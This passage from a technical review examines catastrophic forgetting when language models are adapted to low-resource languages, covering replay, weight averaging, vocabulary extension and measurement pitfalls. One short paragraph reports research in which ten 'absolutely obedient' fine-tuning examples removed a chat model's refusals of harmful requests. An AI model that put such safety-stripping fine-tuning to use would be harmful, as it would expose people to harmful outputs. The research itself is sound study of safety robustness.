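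To find out why, Toukmaji and Flanigan measured Valid Output Recall, the share of outputs that use one of the permitted answers. If a task allows only 0, 1 or 2, an output of 2 is valid even when the right answer is 0, but a sentence containing none of the three is invalid. The table shows averages for the tasks in African languages.

| | Prompting alone | After continual pretraining | After fine-tuning on instructions |
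|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 16.8% | 40.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 97.0% | 23.5% | 4.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 86.8% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| Finding names in text | 65.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% |

The trained models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. They also usually predicted the text of the test questions worse than before. Toukmaji and Flanigan conclude that the models had lost both their grasp of the language and their ability to follow examples, and attribute this to catastrophic forgetting.

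The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second. After continual pretraining, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 36 to 81 on the knowledge questions but fell from 84 to 12 on news articles. The models had apparently become better at predicting ordinary prose but worse at predicting text that resembled a test.

The models also had little ability to lose. In Hausa, the prompted Llama 2 solved about 2% of the mathematics problems and classified 33.6% of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Nearly all of its mathematics answers were valid in form but wrong. The training mainly made the models stop answering in the requested form.

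The training settings were also harsh. The models made six passes over the text with the learning rate from Llama 2's original training, but processed only one passage of about a thousand tokens at a time, which makes each update noisy. Gentler training might have done less damage. Every test was in a target language, so the study does not show what happened to the models' English.

### Does an unusable answer count as a lost ability?

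The two studies interpret similar failures differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos see a missing answer line as a formatting fault in a model that has forgotten little, while Toukmaji and Flanigan treat a missing label as evidence of forgetting.

Failing to follow a requested format is a real loss for someone who uses the model. If a company's software reads the last line of each answer to decide where to send a customer, a model that omits that line a quarter of the time is unreliable, even if it knows where the customer should go. Following a format is also itself an ability, and almost all that IFEval tests. A measure of the alignment tax should therefore include these failures.

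The right remedy depends on whether the model still has the knowledge. If it does, a small amount of training may be enough, as with the 2,000 prompts that repaired the Qwen model's final lines. If the knowledge is gone, the developer has to teach it again or prevent the loss in the first place. Developers can't tell which remedy they need from a score that counts every unusable answer as wrong.

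### Skills that return after a little training

One way to test whether a model has really forgotten a skill is to try to restore it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge survives. It describes performance as the sum of that knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply the knowledge to a particular task.

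The researchers tested the idea on facts about invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. The model first learned about 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

They then trained the damaged model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It answered about 96% correctly, even when they used the model from the end of the training on new people. The short retraining contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept them all along.

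Zheng and colleagues also trained a chat model, Llama 2 7B, to stop refusing harmful requests, using ten examples with instructions to be absolutely obedient. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the old behavior had survived, because a model that had simply learned to refuse everything would get the same score.

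Other work has found traces of knowledge inside models that no longer express it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another. Learning a fact raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it. When later facts made the model fail every question about that earlier fact, about 69% of the increase remained. Most of the model's wrong answers gave the newest fact.

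Some forgetting is real, however. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) separates two processes in the same training run. Training on new facts with similar answers shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. This makes the old facts inaccessible, but their representations remain distinct from one another. Each old fact's representation also drifts slowly in its own way, which does lasting damage.

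The researchers tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a small relative of the models in the Igbo and Nepali experiments. After training it on new facts, they removed the largest component from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size restored none. When the new facts were about invented people, the model also recovered many old facts without the edit as training continued, but it never did so when they were about real products, and only the edit restored the old facts then. The slow drift remained in both cases.

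A model trained on Igbo also sees thousands of examples with something in common, so a similar shared shift could explain part of its loss of English ability. The early collapse of chat ability in OLMo 2 would fit this explanation. But these experiments concern isolated facts, and skills such as holding a conversation or writing code may behave differently.

### What a sound measurement would include

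A team needs at least a few training runs with different seeds before it can attribute a loss to the new language. Eleven runs per recipe will often be too expensive, but even a second run would show whether a three-point difference could come from the seed alone.

The team should also compare individual questions and not only averages. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after, then subtract the number expected from lucky guesses. For a test with k options, the expected share is:

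(share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. Guessing would explain a change from right to wrong on (0.20 ÷ 3) × 0.30, or 2%, of all questions. If 15% of the questions changed from right to wrong, 13% would count as forgotten, which is more than the ten-point drop in accuracy. The formula assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it guesses.

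Even the corrected figure can include questions whose answers the model still knows but the test failed to elicit. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on program code sometimes embedded their answers in code, so the result depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted them. Reports should therefore give the share of answers in the requested format and language alongside the accuracy. Asking both the starting and adapted models the same questions in a second format would show how much the format matters.

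Scoring programs must also handle the conventions of the target language. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, which the program in the Greek study read as 17.5, so it marked five correct answers wrong. The test questions need checking too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had translated most of their mathematics test with a model from the same commercial family as the one that wrote their training traces. The starting model scored 95.6 on the human translations and 90.7 on the machine translations, while the Greek models did slightly better on the machine translations. A test made only of machine translations would have hidden a loss by making the starting model look worse than it was.

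Finally, the team should try a recovery test like that of Zheng and colleagues, training the adapted model briefly on part of an old task and then testing it on questions whose answers that training could not have supplied. The starting model should get the same training, because it may improve too. If the adapted model catches up, most of its loss was a loss of access to abilities it still had. If a gap remains, the brief training was not enough to restore its earlier performance.

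## Why does learning a new language overwrite old abilities?

Many of the weights that help a language model write Python or follow an English instruction also help it predict Igbo. Continual pretraining on Igbo adjusts these shared weights only to lower the loss on Igbo text. Training will still make a change that raises the probability of the next Igbo token slightly but makes the model much worse at arithmetic, because the loss doesn't measure arithmetic.

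### The damage as a formula

Call the loss on some old task L_old, and the change in the weights during the new training Δθ. For small changes, a standard approximation gives the damage to the old task:

ΔL_old ≈ g·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the old loss at the starting weights, and H is the Hessian, which measures the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, drop the first term because training on the old task has already brought the model close to a minimum of the old loss, where the slope is about zero. *PLATE* (2026) makes the same simplification for small updates. The remaining term grows with the square of the distance the weights move and with the curvature in the direction of movement.

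A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Its loss on old abilities is ½(10x² + 0.1y²), which is lowest at the starting point (0, 0) and a hundred times more sensitive to x than to y. Its loss on the new language is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²], which is lowest at (1, 1).

| Training | End point | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| New loss only | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
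| Both losses added together | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| New loss only, with x frozen | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Training on the new loss alone moves both weights by the same amount, but x causes 5.00 of the 5.05 points of damage. Training on both losses corresponds to replay, which puts old data back into the training mix. In that case, x stops where the two slopes cancel, at 10x = 1 − x, so x = 1/11. Freezing x corresponds to protecting the weights that matter most to old abilities.

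Both remedies avoid more than 98% of the damage, but 40 to 50% of the loss on the new task remains because the two tasks need different values of x. A model with billions of weights may be able to learn the new task through other weights, so the trade-off can be much smaller.

In the example, training on the new loss alone would end at (1, 1) from any starting point. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, derive a similar result for a simplified one-layer model that learns facts. They then trained larger models on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people. Penalizing changes to important weights only slowed the forgetting, while replaying old biographies changed where it ended. Real adaptation runs are less extreme because many settings of a large model's weights fit the new text about equally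 well, and training usually stops before erasing everything.

### Why so much of the change does harm

Changing a large model's weights in most directions barely affects its performance on an old task. Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that the update for a new task points in a roughly random direction, so they reasoned that it would mostly miss the directions that do affect the old task.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training on a new task disproportionately changes the weights in directions to which the old task is sensitive. They trained small networks on one task and then another, and compared the change in the weights with the curvature of the first task's loss. Nearly 10% of the change lay along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions. Random changes of the same size caused almost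 no forgetting. They estimated that the overlap with sensitive directions made the damage to the old task about a thousand times larger.

Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that transmit a few patterns strongly and the rest weakly. The old task depends on those strong patterns. Training on the new task computes each update by passing signals forward and backward through the same matrices, so the update is concentrated in the same few patterns. The researchers derived this for simplified networks without nonlinear steps, where the effect requires at least two layers and grows with depth. They did not measure it in large language models, so the thousandfold figure may not apply to them.

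Experiments on language models provide some evidence that curvature matters. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) trained models on safety and capability tasks in sequence. The curvature after the first task accounted for 85% of the variation in how much of that task the models later forgot. Higher curvature after safety training could explain why models lose safety behavior so easily.

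The approximation holds only near the starting point. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that Mirzadeh and colleagues' bound on forgetting becomes meaningless when the weights move far, although curvature still correlated with forgetting in the paper's experiments. The formula also describes loss, not test scores, so it does not directly predict the sudden drops in chat ability early in the Igbo training and during training on Basque.

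### Is the model full?

Another possible cause is limited storage capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A small model trained on a huge amount of text may have used nearly all of its capacity, and could then store Spanish only by discarding some English.

One study compared a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter with a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Both were then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. In further tests, a strong penalty kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss, even after 100 passes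 through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

A full model therefore has to forget, but most of the loss in ordinary language adaptation probably has another cause. OLMo 2 13B lost about as much as the 7B version. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* allows a closer comparison between two Qwen models. Qwen2.5 7B was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 14B on 36 trillion, or about 2,600 per parameter each. After continual pretraining on Amharic, the share of English instructions followed fell from 70% to 40% in Qwen2.5 but only from 65% to 57% in Qwen3. The models differ in other ways, but fullness, measured as tokens per parameter, cannot explain the gap.

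How a model is trained also affects how much it forgets, even when it learns the same amount. Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish at different learning rates, which set the size of each update, until all of them reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting but needed proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate further reductions helped little. Models pretrained with a high learning rate also forgot less. This fits the curvature explanation, since high rates tend to leave a model in a flatter region of the loss.

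### Replay text written by the model itself

If forgetting happens because the loss ignores old abilities, adding them back should prevent it. Developers often cannot do this directly, because few companies publish their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues had the model write the replay text itself. Before training begins, they save a frozen copy and sample text from it. They then minimize

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

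where λ sets the weight given to old behavior. For L_replay they tried two measures. One is the usual next-token loss on the replay text. The other is the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training assign to the next token.

An initial test of self-generated replay used a tiny model that learned addition, then reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Without replay, learning each new task wiped out the model's ability to do the earlier ones. The model forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself.

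In a harder test, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. An instruct model is normally given a request, but when given only the marker that begins a document, this one produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. Ordinary training on Verilog lowered the model's scores on general knowledge and science questions, but adding the KL penalty on self-generated text almost completely prevented this. The penalty worked equally well on text from the public training data of a different model, OLMo 3.

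Replaying the same OLMo 3 text with next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. This loss trained Llama to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only penalized changes in its predictions on that text. Whether replay reduces forgetting therefore depends on the loss as well as the text.

The result is promising for languages whose developers lack the original data, but the study did not adapt a large model to a low-resource language. Most experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. The Verilog test also used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge. It did not measure conversation or refusals, and text that resembles pretraining data may contain few examples of either.

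### Does a more distant language do more damage?

There is only weak evidence that a language very different from English disturbs a model's English more than a similar one does. Peng and colleagues found harmful alignment even when a network learned to classify images and then to judge the sentiment of sentences, two tasks whose data have almost nothing in common.

In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Spanish, German or Arabic and measured its loss on English text, which was 2.01 before training. When they used LoRA, the English loss rose by 0.66 after Spanish, 0.49 after German and 0.46 after Arabic, the most distant of the three from English.

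With full fine-tuning, Arabic instead raised the English loss the most, by 11.95, compared with 9.83 for Spanish and 9.81 for German. But these models were broken. Their English losses ended between 11.8 and 14.0, while random guessing among Qwen's 152,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9. They also predicted the new languages worse than the LoRA models did. This collapse shows that the training was too harsh, and its size is weak evidence about language distance.

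The LoRA figures fit the earlier pattern in OLMo 2 13B, which lost the most coding ability when adapted to the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. But the differences between the LoRA figures are small and come from one model.

### Training without the chat format

Continual pretraining on raw text also makes a model steadily less likely to produce the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Each training step lowers the probability of the tokens that did not come next, and these markers never appear in the raw text. A model that no longer produces them reliably could behave as if it had lost its chat skills, even if it still has them.

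*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* tests this by training Llama 3.1 8B on seven languages and then copying the original weights for the markers back into the adapted models. This raised the average score on English mathematics problems from 33% to 40%, compared with 84% before adaptation. The models still followed 34% of English instructions, compared with 73% before adaptation. Damaged markers therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

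Copying the markers helped more when the researchers had also blended the adapted model's weights with the original's. In the blended model, copying them raised the mathematics score from 37% to 58%. Intact markers probably help little until the rest of the model responds to them properly again.

Raw text may also do harm by training an instruct model to continue documents instead of answering requests. The earlier BLOOMZ experiment supports this, since the model kept its ability to do the task when the German training took place on the base model. But training on requests and answers can also cause forgetting, as the loss of refusals in Hawkins and colleagues' experiments showed.

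### Narrow data teaches the wrong rule

A model cannot learn when to do something else from training examples that all call for the same thing. Pethkar and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 1,000 multiplication problems in which a new symbol replaced the multiplication sign. After full fine-tuning, it solved 77% of new problems with that symbol, but its accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0%. On 76% of the addition problems, it gave the product of the two numbers. Every training example called for multiplication, so the model could get them all right by multiplying any two numbers, regardless of the symbol between them.

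A model trained only on Igbo documents can lower its loss by making Igbo words more likely everywhere, including in answers to English questions. This would produce the code-mixing seen in the OLMo 2 models. Zhang and colleagues partly blame imitating fixed answers token by token, and they tested this argument in Tibetan with reinforcement learning.

The same problem appears in translation. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues compared two dedicated translation models and three instruct models, ranging from 175 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on directions absent from the training, such as German to Czech.

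Liu and Niehues trained Llama 3 8B on 117,000 sentence pairs, all with English on one side. When translating between two non-English languages, the model wrote in the requested language 85% of the time before this training and 22% afterwards. They think it had learned to treat a German sentence as a cue to write English. When they instead trained it with instructions in the target language, it wrote in the requested language 82% of the time, and its translations were better than before training. The sentence pairs were the same, so most of the loss came from the way the task was presented.

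### When translation models forget

The amount of training data also affected how much the models forgot. Most forgot little after training on the 117,000 sentence pairs, but forgetting was much worse after training on a different set of 54 million, which paired English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. The dedicated translation models almost completely lost the ability to translate into Indonesian, which was not in that data.

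The larger set was also of lower quality, so Liu and Niehues drew samples of different sizes from it to isolate the effect of size. Performance on the untrained directions hardly changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair, began to fall with 120,000, and fell severely with 1.2 million. Larger models lost less performance than smaller ones of the same family. The researchers conclude that the amount of new data relative to model size is a main determinant of forgetting. But more data also means more updates, which usually move the weights farther, so the result does not show that the models ran out of capacity.

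The instruction format also made a difference. Liu and Niehues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B once with written instructions and once with a code for each language, as the dedicated translation models use. The table gives the average quality of translations into languages absent from the training. COMET is a trained quality score designed to agree with human judges, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

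| | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| After training with written instructions | 65.3 | 6.8 |
| After training with language codes | 60.9 | 5.2 |

Written instructions led to better results on both measures, probably because the model could already interpret the names of languages it had not trained on. The two measures give different results on whether the model with written instructions improved at all, and COMET can be unreliable when a translation is in the wrong language.

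LoRA gave no clear advantage over full fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues suggest that this is because the models were already familiar with translation, whereas the studies in which LoRA reduced forgetting used less familiar material, such as code. In mathematics, Marek and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. These results concern particular settings, but they show that training fewer parameters does not always reduce forgetting.

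### Adding new tokens

Developers often add target-language tokens to the vocabulary so that the model needs fewer steps to process text in that language. With its original tokenizer, Qwen2.5 needs about 3.5 times as many steps to process Amharic text. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, adding 10,000 tokens for each language made the models generate text in the new languages two to six times faster.

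The researchers also trained the same models without new tokens, which lets us separate the two effects. In both cases, they trained the token weights and the two layers nearest each end of the model. The table gives averages over seven languages.

| English test | Starting model | New text only | New text and new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 70% | 67% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions obeyed | 70% | 37% | 40% |
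| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 84% | 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions obeyed | 73% | 30% | 34% |

Adding new tokens lowered both models' mathematics scores by about 16 points but did not make their instruction following any worse, perhaps because training on the text alone had already damaged it so much. The extra harm was easier to see in Qwen3 14B, which the text alone had damaged less. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 30.7 to 27.1 after training on Telugu text, but to 6.7 when the researchers also added tokens.

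New tokens can interfere with a model's English because they compete with the old ones at every position in the output. Each new token starts with the average weights of the pieces it replaces, and the model must then learn to use it during training. When Qwen2.5 models with enlarged vocabularies translated into English, at most 71% of the tokens they produced came from the original vocabulary.

The damage depends on which other weights the developers train. Pethkar and colleagues repeated their multiplication experiment but trained only the 3,072 numbers that represent the new symbol. The model solved 81% of the problems with that symbol and still got every addition right, because the weights it used for addition had not changed. They applied the same method to the new Spanish, German and Arabic tokens, and the loss on English text changed by no more than 0.08. But they measured only how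 well the models predicted text, so it is unclear whether a model can learn to hold a conversation in a new language this way.

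## Does mixing in old data prevent the loss?

Replay, the mixing of old data into the new training, usually prevents most of the loss. In the two-weight example, replay made the model much worse at the new task, but in real training runs this effect is often small. Replay can even improve performance on the new task. In a detailed study of Basque, a model learned to answer Basque questions better when a fifth of its training text was English.

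### Basque with and without English

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) started from Llama 2 7B, a base model whose pretraining text was less than 0.005% Basque. They trained one copy only on a corpus of 4.7 billion Basque tokens, and another on a mix of 80% Basque from that corpus and 20% English from the Pile, a public collection of text. Both copies were trained for 10,000 steps, so the second was trained on about a fifth less Basque.

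The researchers measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on Basque text that the models had not seen. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions in Basque, covering trivia, language proficiency, exams and reading. Most prompts began with five solved examples.

Answering such questions takes both some knowledge of Basque and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. To measure in-context learning separately, the researchers built Copain, a test of 1,050 items that contain no words in any language. In one item, the prompt gives the examples "85, 24, 63: 85", "29, 47, 79: 79" and "59, 77, 41: 77", and the model has to complete "19, 81, 88:". The answer is 88, because each example ends with the largest number in its list. Other items ask for the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd one, or the letter that comes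 first or last alphabetically.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Perplexity in Basque | Basque questions | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque, with English in the first tenth of training | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only, averaging the weights | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
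| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.4% | 29.4% |

The models trained with and without English predicted Basque text about equally well, but only the one trained with English became clearly better at answering questions. The model trained on Basque alone hardly improved on its starting score, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The model's Copain score shows how badly its in-context learning had suffered. Picking an item at random from each list would score about 31%, but the model scored 20.1%, so it must often have failed to answer with an item from the list. It may therefore have known more Basque than it could show in this format. A short round of training on solved questions, like the recovery tests of Zheng and colleagues, might have shown whether the model lacked the knowledge or just couldn't follow the format.

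### The damage happens in the first steps

Without English in the training data, the Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly and only in part, whereas with English it fell slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed level. The effect on the Basque questions appeared much later. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the model trained with English gained 8 points, while the other never improved much. Perplexity was nearly identical in the two runs, so tracking it alone would not have revealed these differences.

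Elhady and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. By step 100, the model trained on Basque alone had moved 7 times as far as the one trained on both Basque and English, and by step 1,000 it had moved 15 times as far. This fits the approximation in which damage grows with the square of the distance. However, the researchers also report that the Basque-only model moved farther in its first 10 steps than the mixed-data model did in its whole run, which is puzzling because the learning rate was then only about 1% of its peak.

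If the damage comes from the sudden switch of language, including English text should matter only at the start of training. The researchers tested this by including English for only the first 1,000 steps, and the results were about as good as with English throughout. If English was also one-fifth of the text in those steps, it made up only about 2% of all the training text.

They also tried to limit the movement of the weights directly, without any English. Every η steps, they replaced the weights with a weighted average of their current and earlier values:

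θ_t = α θ_{t−η} + (1 − α) θ′_t

Here θ′_t stands for the weights just after the latest update, θ_{t−η} for the weights η steps earlier, and θ_t for the weights that training continues from. They set α to 0.92 and, for Basque, averaged after every step (η = 1). If an update moves a weight from 1.00 to 1.10, averaging changes it to 0.92 × 1.00 + 0.08 × 1.10 = 1.008.

The averaged model matched the model trained with English mixed in on the Basque questions and on Copain, but it solved fewer mathematics problems in Basque. The starting model solved 2.4% of those problems, the Basque-only model 1.9%, the averaged model 5.6%, and the model trained with English 9.6%.

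The averaging result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' early experiments. Taken literally, the formula with η = 1 shrinks every update to 8% of its size. A learning rate 12.5 times lower would do the same. But when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the model learned much less Basque and still lost a third of its Copain score. Someone should repeat the averaging experiment before developers rely on it.

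The LoRA run kept most of the Copain score and predicted Basque nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but it did no better on the Basque questions. Preserving in-context learning therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for good answers in Basque.

### English helps weak models most

Elhady and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models in Basque, and with Llama 2 7B in Arabic and Indonesian. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training without English, and after training with 20% English.

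| | Questions in the target language | Copain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5 → 35.2 / 42.5 | 49.2 → 29.4 / 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.2 → 46.0 / 49.4 | 51.9 → 43.6 / 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3 → 54.8 / 55.8 | 41.3 → 41.2 / 42.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5 → 32.7 / 34.3 | 44.7 → 23.8 / 32.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7 → 26.9 / 30.8 | 44.7 → 27.3 / 30.8 |

Mixing in English improved every score, but it did not always prevent the loss. In Arabic and Indonesian, the Copain score still ended close to the 31% expected from random guessing. The substitutes worked better for Arabic, where using English in only the first tenth of training left the score at 39.7% and averaging the weights every ten steps left it at 42.8%. For Indonesian, neither method raised the score above 34%.

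Llama 3.1 8B gained less than one point on the Basque questions from the English text, compared with more than seven for Llama 2 13B. The researchers think this is because Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 could already predict Basque fairly well, so the switch disrupted them less. Today's open models resemble Llama 3.1 more than Llama 2, so a developer adapting one to Basque will probably see a modest benefit. For a language that barely appears in a current model's training data, such as Igbo, the Llama 2 results may be the better guide.

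All of these were base models, and the study did not test English knowledge, conversation or refusals.

### Why old data can help the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that the benefit to the new task extends beyond languages. They pretrained small models with 150 million parameters on web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. In one set of runs, they mixed web text into this second stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

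Models trained with the best share of replayed web text predicted unseen target text better than models trained without replay. Matching that result without replay would have required 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics, or 1.09 times as much for code. Replay helped most when the target material was absent from pretraining. When the researchers moved three-quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer helped. Similarly, English replay hardly helped Llama 3.1 in Basque.

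They suggest two reasons. Training is unstable for a few steps after the data change, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model that trains only on a small dataset also tends to memorize its quirks, and mixing in other text counteracts this. The two-weight example leaves out both effects. It measures the new loss on the training task itself, so old data can only increase it.

Kotha and Liang then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million Basque tokens. Mixing in general web text raised its accuracy by up to 2% on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning. The gain is small, but it appeared with many different proportions of web text, so it is unlikely to come from a single lucky run.

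### How much old data is enough?

Replay takes up training time. If a fraction ρ of the mix is old text and the developer wants to use all the new text, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. A 20% share makes it 1.25 times as long, and a 50% share doubles it. If the number of steps is fixed, each old passage replaces a new one. For many low-resource languages the extra time is manageable because there is little new text.

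No single share of old data works best everywhere. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, replacing part of the mathematics text with web text from the model's pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version on solved problems and tested it on school mathematics.

| Web text in the mix | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
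| 1.6 billion tokens (3%) | 16.2% |
| 8 billion tokens (16%) | 21.0% |
| 16 billion tokens (32%) | 15.2% |

The researchers recommend a share of "around 5%", but their best run used 16%. The scores also fall, rise and fall again, which looks more like variation between training runs than a real optimum. Their general tests support replay itself more clearly, because the models with 8 billion tokens of web text scored higher than those with none at every length of training.

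Averages over several tests can hide the effects of replay. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) adapted CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, to Québec French. They used LoRA and a fixed budget of 30 million tokens, half from formal sources such as novels and news and half informal, such as web forums. They then replaced part of this text with standard French.

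| Share of standard French | Québec expressions | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.5 | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| None | 33.7 | 40.8 | 50.8 |
| 10% | 33.9 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| 25% | 33.7 | 48.1 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 50.1 | 43.1 |

The score on the expressions test, which asks for the meaning of regional idioms, held steady even when standard French had replaced half of the Québec text. Replay recovered about 60% of the loss in reading comprehension, but over the same range the model got steadily worse at judging whether a film review was positive or negative. The average over four standard French tests therefore stayed near 39, which on its own would wrongly suggest that replay had no effect.

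Khan and colleagues conclude that standard French restores reasoning but pulls the model away from the colloquial language of film reviews. Their other experiments cast doubt on the second claim. When they left forum and social media posts out of the Québec text, the film-review score rose from 53.1 to 65.0, but it should have fallen if the task depended on colloquial language.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Each question on both tests has two possible answers, and random guessing scores about 50. A model that scores well below 50 is probably giving one answer too often, so some of these changes may reflect a shift in that bias. In addition, the reading test has only 178 questions.

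At a 25% share of old text, a mix of French and English restored reading comprehension about as well as French alone (48.0 against 48.1). Developers who are short of text in the language being tested can apparently also use old text in another language that the model knew well.

### A thousand recordings per language

Concina, Fong and colleagues (2026) found that a little replay can also undo a near-total collapse in *MEUSLI*, a system that transcribes speech in 28 European languages. The speech recognizer Whisper turns the sound into numerical features, a small projector network converts these into a form that a language model can read, and the language model writes the text. They train the projector and a small LoRA addition to the language model.

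The finished system was trained on 30 hours of Ukrainian, a new language for it. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the system writes many extra words.

| Word error rate | Before | After Ukrainian only | After Ukrainian with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 107% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
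| Spanish | 4.1% | 90.3% | 4.8% |
| Italian | 3.3% | 39.3% | 5.9% |
| Polish | 8.7% | 100.6% | 11.0% |
| Czech | 11.3% | 108.0% | 15.2% |
| English | 6.3% | 9.0% | 5.2% |

After training on Ukrainian alone, the system produced Ukrainian text for speech in other languages. Replaying 1,000 recordings per language removed nearly all of this damage, while the error rate in Ukrainian rose by only 1.2 points. Across the eight older languages tested, the average error rate went from 8.0% to 59.0% without replay and to 9.8% with it. Even with replay, the system made about 22% more errors in these languages than before the Ukrainian training.

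Losses were largest for Polish and Czech, which are Slavic like Ukrainian, and smallest for English. This is further evidence against the idea that adapting to a more distant language does more harm. A system that has just learned to write Ukrainian may easily confuse a related language with it. The fast recovery also suggests that the system retained its Spanish and had mainly stopped using it. But Concina and colleagues trained so few weights that the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

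### Choosing what to replay, and when

Most developers decide in advance how much old text to mix in, then sample that text at random. Two methods from 2026 instead choose the old passages that the model is currently forgetting.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their method *Replay on Demand*. At each step, the training program collects twice as many passages as it needs, half old and half new, and gives each a score. For an old passage, the score is the model's current loss minus the starting model's loss, which shows how much the model has forgotten. For a new passage, it is the current loss minus the loss of a reference model that has already trained fully on the new text, which shows how much the model still has to learn. The program trains on the passages with the highest scores, whether old or new.

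The model has forgotten nothing at the start, so it trains almost entirely on new text. The share of old text then rises to 19–32% late in training. The researchers tried the method on legal text and on German, which is not a low-resource language. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B after training on German.

| | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
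| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Fixed share of 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
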